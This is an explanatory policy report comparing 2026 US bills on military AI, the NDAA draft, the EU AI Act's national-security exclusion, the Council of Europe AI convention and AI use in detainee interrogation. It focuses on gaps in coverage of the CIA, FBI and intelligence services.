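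People also have little power to enforce the AI rules in court. NSPM-11 states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, and OMB wrote that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public. A person harmed by a benefits agency's untested model would need to rely on another law, such as a statute that allows appeals over lost benefits. Someone on a secret intelligence list may not know there is anything to appeal. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can investigate such uses. Bills before Congress in 2026 would put some limits on military AI into statute.

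State laws on frontier AI do not restrict how federal agencies use the models they buy. California's 2025 law and New York's RAISE Act require the companies that develop the most capable models to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. The US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. A developer may therefore have to publish its plan for preventing catastrophic risks from a model that it also sells to the CIA, but the CIA does not have to tell the state how it uses the model.

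## Would the 2026 bills on military AI leave out the intelligence agencies?

The main Senate bills on military AI in 2026 apply to the Department of Defense. They would limit the nine intelligence agencies inside the department, including the NSA, but not the CIA, the FBI or Homeland Security. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also apply its bans to other agencies that receive AI systems or analysis from the Pentagon. In November, Congress was still negotiating the annual defence policy law, the NDAA, which may include some of the bills' limits.

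In the few months before the bills, the military used AI to help choose targets in a war with Iran, and the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over limits on its models. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of the proposals, a Pentagon official swore in a court filing that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

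### The five bills

Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* consists almost entirely of three bans. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, and Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* also restrict surveillance, and they add rules on weapons, testing and reporting. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, deal mainly with weapons.

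| Bill | Whom it binds | Main limits and exceptions | Records and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Defense Department | Bans AI for launching nuclear weapons, for monitoring people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", and for lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The Secretary can waive only the limits on autonomous weapons. | Notice to Congress within five days of a waiver |
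| Schiff | Defense Department, and agencies that receive its AI systems or products | Bans tracking the location of anyone in the United States, in most cases without a court order, among other uses. Exempts cyber tools, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. | Reports twice a year to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees |
| Gillibrand | Defense Department | Bans six kinds of AI analysis of US persons in the United States. Exempts cyber defence, specific threats to the department, and analysis with the person's consent. | Usually 15 days' notice to the armed services committees before the first use of a high-risk type of AI |
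| Kelly | Defense Department | Requires commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. | Records of targeting decisions |
| Coons and Reed | Defense Department | Requires testing and human oversight of AI weapons. Exempts some systems from review, including supervised ones that the Secretary finds safer than the alternatives, if Congress does not object. | Notice to Congress of exempt systems |

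A House bill has the same scope. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that the bill, from Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, would require the Defense Department to keep humans in control of intentionally lethal AI weapons. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The bill would exempt missile defence.

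The limits on weapons matter to the CIA because the agency has carried out its own drone strikes. If the CIA bought a drone that chose its own targets, none of these bills would apply. If the Air Force developed the drone and the CIA flew it, Schiff's design rules would apply during development, because they cover any such weapon that the department designs, tests or buys. But a CIA officer who ordered a strike would not qualify as the accountable commander required by Schiff's bill, who must be a commissioned officer in the military chain of command.

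### Slotkin's test for monitoring people

Slotkin's bill would bar the Defense Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals or groups in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", a phrase the bill does not define.

"Individualized" presumably means the reason must apply to the particular person, not to everyone who lives in a neighbourhood or visits a website. "Articulable" means an official can put the reason into words, so an analyst could not rely on a hunch, or on a high score from a model that nobody can explain. The wording resembles the Supreme Court's rule that a police officer must justify a brief stop with "specific and articulable facts".

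But Slotkin's bill requires a legal basis, while the police rule requires facts. A surveillance-court order naming the person would clearly be enough. A department lawyer might argue that a general legal power, such as the power to protect military bases, is also enough when an analyst has some reason to look at that person. The bill doesn't require a judge to agree or anyone to write the reason down.

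The ban also protects groups, which makes "individualized" harder to apply. If the department has a good reason to monitor the leader of a protest organization, an analyst could use AI to map its members only if that reason covers the whole organization. The word "individualized" suggests that each member needs a separate reason, but the bill leaves this to the department's lawyers.

Other parts of the text are firmer. The ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so the department could not avoid it by buying data from a broker. It protects everyone in the United States, including foreign visitors. Even with a legal basis, the department could not use AI solely to monitor speech, worship or other constitutionally protected activity. The word "solely" weakens this limit, because an agency could usually name a second purpose.

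The Secretary of Defense could not waive the ban on monitoring. The waiver covers only autonomous weapons, lasts up to a year at a time, and requires the Secretary to certify that the system makes no more errors than trained humans doing the same work. That condition could be hard to meet, and a weapon with the early test record of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, would not have met it. Just Security reports that Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time in those tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

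Slotkin's bill set no accuracy requirement for monitoring, so with a sufficient legal basis, the department could profile someone using a model that was often wrong. The department also would not have to report how it interpreted the legal-basis test. Congress would learn about a weapons waiver within five days, but it might never learn that department lawyers had decided a broad intelligence power counted as an individualized legal basis.

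### Stricter bans with larger exceptions

Schiff's bill would bar the department from using AI to track or infer a person's past, present or future location in the United States without an individualized court order or warrant, unless the Constitution or federal law otherwise required it. The bill would also ban inferring someone's religion, immigration status or political identity, and that clause has no exception for lawful investigations.

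Schiff's office traces several of these bans to the separate rules that the Biden administration wrote for national security systems in 2024 (*Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026). Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June, three days after Trump revoked those rules. A statute would be harder to revoke, but this one would restore the bans for fewer agencies, leaving out the CIA, which the 2024 rules covered.

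The exceptions in Schiff's bill could undo much of its protection against surveillance. They apply to the bans on surveillance as well as the rules on weapons, and one covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Software that tracks phones is not a weapon, so if it searches the data and picks out people with little human help, the department could call it an autonomous system and claim the exception. The department would have a weaker claim for a program that an analyst directs at every step, so the ban might restrict only the less powerful tool. Another exception, for unarmed platforms, could cover a surveillance drone.

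This is probably a drafting mistake. The bill has others, including a reference to a nonexistent paragraph. Nearly all the surveillance that Schiff's bill bans would involve software that is not a weapon, so a court should hesitate to read the exception as cancelling the ban. But the department's lawyers would interpret the exception long before a court did, and its plain words would support that reading. Congress could solve the problem by making the exceptions apply only to the weapons rules.

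Gillibrand's bill comes closest to a list that an analyst could check. It would forbid the department to use AI on information about a US person in the United States in order to

- identify the person across different sets of data;
- track the person or study their habits and movements;
- map the person's contacts and associations;
- give the person a risk score or similar prediction;
- create or keep a watchlist, dossier or other lasting profile; or
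- select the person for attention from investigators, the military or the police.

The term "US person" comes from FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, and includes citizens and permanent residents. A protection limited to US persons would not cover a student on a temporary visa, though Slotkin's and Schiff's bills would.

The last item on the list ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorizes and that has a "lawful and documented predicate", meaning a recorded reason for starting the inquiry. As the bill is laid out, the exception applies only to that item. The NSA then could not use AI to map a suspected spy's contacts, even with a court order, unless another exception applied. Gillibrand probably did not intend this, and a government lawyer would argue that the exception covers all six items. The words "in any armed conflict" cause a similar problem in the 2015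 interrogation law.

Intelligence agencies could also dispute how two other provisions apply to them. One lets the department use AI for counterintelligence or to protect its forces, if the purpose is to identify, assess or warn of a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to its people or property. The other forbids analysing purchased or leaked data for the "primary purpose" of getting around legal protections for US persons. An agency could answer that its primary purpose was to find a spy, and that it bought the data because that was quicker than getting a warrant.

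Gillibrand's reporting rules are better suited to surveillance than Slotkin's. The department would have to treat this kind of domestic analysis as high-risk, get approval from a very senior official before using it, and normally tell the armed services committees 15 days in advance. In extraordinary circumstances, it could tell them up to 48 hours afterwards. But the notice covers a category of use, so Congress would not hear about each person the department profiled.

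### What entered the defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft's AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted these provisions into the base text. Like Coons and Reed, the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

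Section 1647 would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Just Security explains that they would have to be able to supervise or stop a system, make sure it followed the law, and understand the setting where they were using it. The department would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment each needs, test them in realistic conditions and keep a record of failures. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep a human chain of command responsible for every weapon.

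The committee's draft also contains bans on the same three subjects as Slotkin's bill, but without her waiver. Just Security calls this stronger, which is true for autonomous weapons, but omitting the waiver makes no difference for surveillance because Slotkin's waiver never covered monitoring.

Accounts of the surveillance ban differ in emphasis. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Just Security referred to "certain" domestic surveillance activities. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. All three describe rules for the military, not the whole government.

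The same draft would make AI much easier to use across the department. Section 1641 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would have the Pentagon build a shared system for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited human help. Personnel could search a registry for approved agents and connect them to the department's data. Section 1642 would require binding security standards on which data an agent may use and what it may do. The Pentagon would have to work with its own intelligence agencies on both the system and the standards. The standards could stop an agent from opening files without permission, but they would not settle whether an analyst with permission should use the agent to profile someone.

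The House version does less. According to Just Security, section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would make the Pentagon add requirements on human responsibility, testing and record-keeping to its directive on autonomous weapons, and extend the directive to AI that influences decisions about force. Just Security lists no House ban on domestic monitoring. Because the directive is agency policy, the Pentagon would write most of the detail and could revise it later.

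House and Senate negotiators therefore had a choice to make about surveillance. In 2015, negotiators weakened a similar provision on interrogation by removing the ban on force, threats and promises from the FBI's exemption. Work on a combined bill was still under way as of November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain because the parties disagreed about total defence spending and the conflict with Iran, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

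Congress could instead limit the CIA through its annual intelligence authorization bill, which is S. 4615 in the Senate for fiscal 2027. It tried this for interrogation in 2008, but President Bush vetoed the bill. To match Slotkin's limits, an intelligence bill would have to forbid particular uses of AI. If it only required the CIA to report on a model, review it or label its output, the agency could comply and still profile anyone the general law allowed it to.

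### One resident and four agencies

Suppose a permanent resident in Ohio has weather and shopping apps on his phone that sell his location to a data broker. An agency buys a year of location records for his city and uses AI to identify his phone from its location each night. The model then lists the places he visits and estimates the chance that he works for a foreign government. The agency has no court order and had no particular reason to suspect him.

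If the NSA did this, it would break Slotkin's rule, even if it bought the data, because it would have no legal basis specific to him. It would also break Schiff's rule on location tracking, unless it could use the exception for autonomous systems that are not weapons. Gillibrand's bill forbids identifying him across datasets, studying his movements and scoring him, and the NSA would have done all three. The agency might claim the counterintelligence exception by saying it was trying to identify a threat to military personnel. That argument is poor if the agency started with a whole city and no specific threat, but the word "identify" makes it possible.

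None of the three bills would stop the CIA. The National Security Act of 1947 would make the work difficult, because it denies the agency police powers and "internal security functions". If the CIA had a foreign-intelligence reason for looking at the man, its lawyers would have to apply the Attorney General's procedures under Executive Order 12333, but no rule would specifically limit AI profiling.

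The three bills also leave out the FBI, whose job includes catching spies in the United States. Its agents must follow the Constitution, FISA and the Justice Department's guidelines. The budget office's requirements for high-impact AI do not apply to the bureau when it acts as part of the Intelligence Community.

Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement would have to test the model and assess its impact, but the department's intelligence office would not. The department's own ban on improper large-scale surveillance might also apply, unless its chief AI officer waived it.

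Profiling harms the man's privacy in much the same way whichever agency does it. He may be worse off if the FBI or Homeland Security profiles him than if the NSA does, because the FBI can investigate and arrest him, and Homeland Security can stop him at the border or try to deport him.

### When one agency works for another

Agencies share systems and information, so limits on the NSA would matter less if the FBI could get the same profile from another agency. The three bills treat such transfers differently.

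| Arrangement | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Schiff, if no exception applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA profiles the man at the FBI's request | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it |
| The NSA gives the FBI its model, and the FBI profiles him | Does not apply to the FBI | Does not apply to the FBI | Applies the same bans to the FBI |
| The FBI profiles him and sends the NSA the result | Applies only if the NSA then uses AI on it | Applies only if the NSA then uses AI on it | Applies in some cases |

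Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bans forbid the Defense Department to use AI in certain ways. They don't mention other agencies, but they would still apply if the department were doing the work at the FBI's request. Schiff's bill explicitly applies its bans to "operational support to any other agencies" and to the department's part in joint task forces, whichever agency leads them.

Only Schiff's bill addresses the second arrangement. If the Pentagon shares a system, data or analysis derived from AI that the bill covers, the receiving agency would have to follow the same bans when it uses, searches or passes on what it received. In the example, the FBI could not run the NSA's model on the man's location without a court order. The bans would also apply to the NSA's analysis if the FBI sent it on to Homeland Security, at least on a natural reading of the limit on "further dissemination".

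Enforcing this would be hard. Schiff's bill would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the receiving agency complies, but the Secretary cannot give the FBI orders. He could ask for assurances and stop sharing if the bureau broke them. He might not learn of a violation, however, because the bill does not require the receiving agency to keep records for the Pentagon or to let anyone inspect its searches.

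In the third arrangement, the FBI does the profiling and the NSA only reads the result. Schiff's bill forbids the department to use covered AI to obtain personal data about a US person from another agency "for a fee or other consideration", if that agency got the data in a way that would have been illegal for the department. If the FBI sent the profile for free, that clause would not apply. The clause on task forces might apply if NSA staff had helped with the work.

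The FBI could also buy its own copy of the same commercial model instead of going through the Pentagon. Schiff defines covered AI to include any AI the department buys or uses, which, read literally, could include the FBI's copy. But a later clause applies the bans to "all activities of the Department" and separately to agencies that receive something from it. That suggests Schiff did not mean to regulate every government customer of a company that also sells to the Pentagon.

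The 2005 interrogation rule had a comparable weakness, because a prisoner lost the manual's protection when the military transferred him to the CIA. But the military had to move the prisoner and give up custody of him, while an agency can copy data or a model to several others in minutes and keep its own copy. Congress therefore has more reason to make a rule follow the data than it had to make one follow a prisoner. Schiff's clause on receiving agencies is the only serious attempt in these bills to do so.

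### How close is the parallel with 2005?

The parallel is close in form, since Congress would again name the Defense Department and not mention the other agencies. The immediate disputes concerned the military, and the senators were trying to influence the NDAA, so they had practical reasons to write the bills this way. But they could have covered other agencies too, as Congress did in 2015 when it used the NDAA to extend the Army manual to the CIA, though it exempted federal law enforcement.

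The agencies outside the rule differ from the CIA in 2005, which was already using methods that the Army manual did not allow. The CIA's profiling of the man in Ohio is hypothetical, and the 1947 law gives it little role in a domestic case like his. The FBI and Homeland Security do domestic work every day, so leaving them out matters more for surveillance. For autonomous weapons, leaving out the CIA matters more, and the resemblance to 2005 is stronger, because the CIA has used lethal force abroad under its own authority.

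In 2005 the military had a closed list of interrogation techniques, and the CIA had a loose standard. Slotkin's "individualized, articulable legal basis" is also a standard, and Defense Department lawyers would interpret it, probably in classified opinions. The difference between the NSA and the FBI under her bill might be fairly small. Gillibrand's list would create a clearer difference.

One argument against worrying about the omission is that existing surveillance law already protects people from every agency. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary from Slotkin's office, partly supports this view: it lists the Constitution, FISA and the National Security Act as protections against government profiling, and describes the ban as reinforcing them. If the ban only repeats those laws, leaving out the FBI and the CIA makes little difference, because the same laws bind them.

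This argument works well for wiretaps. FISA applies to any agency that wants to intercept a call in the United States for foreign intelligence, and using AI does not remove the need for a court order. The argument also works for targeting someone purely for his religion or politics, which the Constitution already forbids.

The argument is much weaker for purchased data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The government had demanded those records rather than bought them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. A court might disagree, but the man in Ohio is unlikely to learn about the purchase and bring a case. Slotkin's words "regardless of the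 origin of the data used" would rule out purchase as an excuse, but only for the Defense Department.

A ban limited to one department could even weaken the general law for other agencies. A lawyer for the FBI could reuse Steven Bradbury's 2007 argument about the Army manual and say that Congress knew how to restrict AI profiling with purchased data and chose to restrict only the Pentagon. The argument would be poor, as it was in 2007, but it could still help an official who wanted approval. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that the ban does not imply permission for anyone else, but the Slotkin, Schiff and Gillibrand bills include no such statement.

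## How far does Europe exclude national security from its AI rules?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) expressly excludes certain purposes, whereas the American bills leave agencies out by not mentioning them. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI that a company sells, or that anyone uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a government agency or a private company does the work.

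The Act therefore doesn't exempt everything an intelligence service does. It would apply if the service used AI to help the police find car thieves, but a contractor using AI to find spies for the service would be exempt. The US budget office's rules depend more on which agency uses the AI.

The exclusion exempts systems from the whole Act, including its outright bans and its testing requirements for "high-risk" systems. It also covers systems that have not been sold or put into service in the EU, if people in the EU use their output only for excluded purposes. A European security service could therefore use a watchlist produced by a foreign partner's model without checking whether the model met EU standards.

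### Why the EU left national security to its members

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". *Recital 24*, one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites this clause. It adds that security work has its own operational needs and that national rules already govern it. It also argues that public international law is the better framework for military AI, especially for lethal force.

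The treaty argument is convincing for a government's own intelligence officers but weaker for the companies that supply them. The EU based most of the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, and selling software to a spy agency is still a commercial transaction, so legislators could have required the company to test its product. Defenders of the exclusion would answer that by controlling what companies may sell to an intelligence service, the EU would also control what the service can use.

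The treaty clause protects national governments, not the EU's own bodies. Europol, which supports national police forces, and Frontex, the border agency, must follow the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

### Systems with more than one use

Many AI systems can serve both an intelligence service and a police force. The recital deals with these "dual use" systems, and with systems that are later used for a different purpose.

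| What happens | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for national security | No | Nobody |
| A company sells a system for national security and policing | Yes, though not to a security service's own use | The company, and the police when they use it |
| The police start using a system built for an intelligence service | Yes, to the police use | The police, who must check the system first |
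| An intelligence service starts using a system sold to the police | Not to the service's use | Nobody, for that use |

An excluded system comes under the Act if it is used, even temporarily, for a purpose that is not excluded. The recital confirms that security services may keep using a dual-use system outside the Act. The exclusion applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is an excluded one, which supports judging each use separately, although the word "exclusively" might suggest that once the police use a system, every other user has to comply too.

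Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the exclusion may have less practical effect than its wording suggests. Security services often depend on commercial developers, who may not find it profitable to build a second version that ignores the Act. She is probably right about the product, since a service that buys the version made for police gets software that the company had to test and document.

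The limits on use, however, depend on who is using the software. The Act's ban on live face recognition, for example, covers only its use by or for the police. A company can lawfully sell the same software to the police and to an intelligence service, and the intelligence service can then scan a crowd with it without any of the permissions the police would need.

Nobody has to certify an AI system's purpose in advance, so the organization using it first decides whether the exclusion applies. A national regulator that found out about the system could disagree. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exclusion means.

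### Exceptions for the police

The Act covers police work even when the police are protecting public security. It makes exceptions for the police, but these relax particular rules and usually add conditions.

The most detailed exception concerns "real-time remote biometric identification", which usually means using cameras to recognize people's faces as they walk through a public place. The police may do this only to

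- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific, imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack; or
- find a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

National law must also allow it, and the police must assess the effects on people's rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if they don't get it they have to stop and delete the results. FISA originally set the same deadline for emergency wiretaps.

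Other exceptions in the Act are looser. It bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality or traits, but it allows AI that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. In urgent cases, the police may start using a high-risk system before it has passed the usual checks if they request authorization without undue delay.

Police register their high-risk AI systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so outsiders would struggle to check them for bias. *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a critique by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, warns that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity".

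Some police rules also vary by country or have not taken effect. Treaty opt-outs allow Ireland and Denmark not to apply certain bans on police AI, including the ban on live face recognition. In 2026 the EU passed an amending law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for police systems now begin in December 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* contains the reasoning for the amendment.

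### A face-recognition system moves to the police

Suppose that in 2028 an intelligence service in an EU country hires a company to build live face recognition for railway stations so it can find foreign spies. The service fills the database with millions of photographs that the company's software copied from the internet.

At this stage the Act does not apply to the service or the company. Without the exclusion, the company would have broken the ban on AI that builds face-recognition databases through untargeted copying from the internet.

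The police then ask to borrow the system to catch pickpockets. This is law enforcement, so the Act applies. The police can't use live recognition because pickpocketing is not one of the listed crimes. If they wanted to find a murder suspect, they could ask a court for permission, provided national law allowed such searches.

The police would also have to make sure that the system met the Act's technical requirements. This could be difficult, since the company had no duty to write the necessary documentation and the design may be classified. The police might also take on the manufacturer's duties, because a user who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can count as its provider.

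The ban covers AI that creates or expands a database of photographs by untargeted copying, but the police could argue that they are only searching an existing one. The EU's data-protection rules for police would still apply, and they allow the use of biometric data only when strictly necessary.

Suppose instead that the intelligence service keeps the system, and the police ask the service to identify someone in a photograph. The Act would apply to the service's search because it defines law enforcement to include work done on behalf of the police. The US budget office's rules are less clear about such requests.

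Terrorism is harder to classify because preventing an attack is both a standard example of national security and one of the purposes for which the Act lets the police use live recognition. If the service looks for a suspected bomber on its own initiative and then tips off the police, it can say that the search served national security. The police could then act on a match made without a judge's approval by a system that regulators could not inspect.

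### The 2020 rulings on phone and internet data

The Court of Justice had already dealt with governments that cited national security to avoid EU law. On 6 October 2020 it issued two judgments about phone and internet records, which show whom people contact, when and from where, but not the content of their messages.

In *Privacy International*, a British campaign group challenged a law that let ministers order telecom companies to hand such records in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The British government argued that, under Article 4(2), EU law did not apply. The Court held that a government's national-security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". EU privacy law covered the companies' processing of customer data whatever the reason for the order, and it did not allow them to hand over everyone's records indiscriminately.

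*La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep records on all their customers. The Court allowed governments to order this for a limited time if they faced a serious and genuine threat to national security that was present or foreseeable, and if a court or an independent body could review the order.

Another part of the French law required telecom companies to run automated searches of their networks for signs of terrorism, using systems that resemble those the AI Act now excludes. The Court accepted this only during a serious threat of the same kind. It also required the search criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person to re-examine any match before the authorities acted against someone. The Court imposed these conditions four years before legislators exempted national-security AI from the Act's similar rules on accuracy and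 human oversight.

The Court also said that the EU privacy law in these cases does not apply when a government intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on a company. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

### Does the AI Act contradict the rulings?

Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that the AI Act ignores a distinction the EU Court of Justice drew in *La Quadrature du Net* between governments acting alone and governments acting through private companies. The Act exempts national-security work whoever carries it out. She treats the Court's case law as part of the EU's highest law, which overrides the Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exemption. She also notes that governments tried to put almost the same words into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, which never became law.

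The reply is that the rulings concerned telecom companies' duties under an existing privacy directive. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) summarize the rulings as bringing those companies' national-security activities under EU law while exempting intelligence services that act alone. The Court did not hold that every new EU law must regulate security work, so on this view legislators were free to decide how far the AI law should reach.

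The reply seems stronger on whether the exclusion is valid. But the Court read the privacy directive's exclusion for state security narrowly, so clear wording doesn't guarantee that the AI Act's exclusion will survive intact. The Court would have less room to read this exclusion narrowly, because the Act explicitly mentions private entities and lacks a clause from the directive that helped the Court reach its conclusion.

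The rulings are more likely to matter through data-protection law, which applies alongside the Act. If a government ordered a phone company to run AI on its customers' records, the company would be exempt from the AI Act but still bound by privacy law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Vogiatzoglou thinks the same should hold whenever a private company first collected the data. That would cover much intelligence work, but an agency analysing data it already held could argue that it was acting alone. She and Tzanou acknowledge that the scope of EU law remains unclear in this area.

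Even full privacy protection would not replace the AI Act. Privacy law controls the use of personal data and requires some accuracy, but it contains nothing as specific as the Act's testing requirements for high-risk systems.

### Who can challenge a claim of national security?

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilize a country, such as terrorism. In later cases it held that road safety and the organization of the courts do not qualify. The Court also requires a threat to national security to be more serious and specific than the general risk of unrest or serious crime, which it treats as a matter of public security.

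This distinction helps a judge looking back at a particular threat, but it is harder for a company to apply when it has to classify its product before any threat exists. Some civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover areas such as border control. In a position paper on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, ECNL (2023) argued that human-rights treaties allow states to restrict rights for national security when the restriction is provided for by law, necessary and proportionate, but do not exempt national security altogether.

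Prabu and Wisniak share this worry but give no example of a government relying on Article 2(3) to avoid the Act. Vogiatzoglou says governments used national security to escape EU oversight in the scandal over Pegasus, a spyware program that can take control of a phone, but the scandal came before the Act.

No government appears to have publicly confirmed relying on the exclusion, but this is weak evidence of how often governments use it, because a service that considers its system exempt does not have to register it or tell a regulator. Enforcement has not tested the exclusion's limits either. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

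### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. It has 46 member states, including Britain and Turkey, and the European Court of Human Rights is part of it. Its AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's (2024) convention, a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The convention does not cover national defence at all. "Related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", so a government could probably claim the national security exemption more easily for a system with mixed purposes. But this exemption is optional, so a country could choose to apply the convention to its security services.

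A country that uses the exemption must still follow international law, including human-rights law, and respect its own democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. It also says that the convention covers dual-use systems when governments use them for purposes other than national security, and covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. The report is a guide to the convention, not an authoritative interpretation of it.

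Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption". Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, quoted by SecurityWeek, said that the convention's principles and obligations were so "overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about legal certainty and enforcement. The conditions add little, because they mostly repeat obligations that countries already have. But members of the Council of Europe can be taken to the European Court of Human Rights for breaching those obligations. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Court reviewed a national-security programme, Britain's bulk interception of communications, and found that it had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister had authorized it instead of someone independent of the government.

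The AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on the delay. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. Because the EU is not a member of the organization, the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Until the convention takes effect, signatories only have to avoid defeating its purpose.

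The EU's ratification will probably not bring its members' intelligence services under the convention either. The EU ratified within its own powers, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and none of the 27 has signed separately. The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which already excluded companies doing national-security work.

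## What law would govern AI used to question a detainee?

No US statute deals specifically with AI in interrogation. The main limit on questioning a detainee in American custody is still the U.S. Army's manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), which since 2015 has bound every agency except federal law enforcement. The Army wrote it for human interrogators, so its effect on AI depends on what the software does.

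| Use of AI | Public record of government use | Does the manual allow it with a prisoner? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarizing | The US military has used translation devices in the field | Yes, as an aid |
| Suggesting questions | None known with prisoners | Yes, if a trained interrogator stays in charge |
| Judging truthfulness | The US Army has used a lie detector with an automatic verdict | Yes, with no accuracy standard |
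| Imitating a voice or person | None known in an interrogation | Depends on the person imitated |
| Conducting the questioning | A CIA experiment and a European border trial | Almost certainly not |

Agencies could be doing more in secret, so the middle column is a minimum.

In 2008 the Army began issuing a handheld lie detector, called PCASS, to troops in Afghanistan. Sensors on a person's hand sent data to an algorithm, which displayed green for truthful, red for deceptive or yellow for inconclusive. That year, msnbc.com reported that the Pentagon put the device's accuracy at 82 to 90 percent, but that this fell to between 63 and 79 percent if inconclusive results were counted.

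A 1983 CIA article, later declassified, describes an experiment in which a program called Analiza questioned a man presented as a suspected agent. Decades later, an EU-funded project called iBorderCtrl used volunteers to test an on-screen border guard that asked travellers questions while software judged their honesty from their faces. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggests that AI may do better than people at police interrogations because it doesn't tire or lose patience. No government is publicly known to have used AI to interrogate prisoners.

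### How well can AI detect lies or persuade people?

In a 2024 study, Alicia von Schenk and colleagues asked 768 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a language model on most of the statements. The model classified about 67 percent of the rest correctly, while human judges did no better than chance. When the researchers offered the model's predictions to other volunteers, only a minority wanted them, but those who did relied on them heavily when deciding whom to accuse of lying.

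In 2025, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine got worse results from general-purpose AI that judged whether people in recordings were lying. In one interrogation-style test, it correctly labeled 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of true statements. If a prisoner gave 100 answers and lied in ten of them, AI with those error rates would label about 81 answers as lies, and 72 of those would be true.

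Neither study tested detainees, who have far more at stake and often speak through an interpreter. A model might misclassify fear or an unfamiliar way of speaking as deceit. The Army warns its interrogators that questioning makes some honest people nervous and that avoiding eye contact is polite in some Asian countries.

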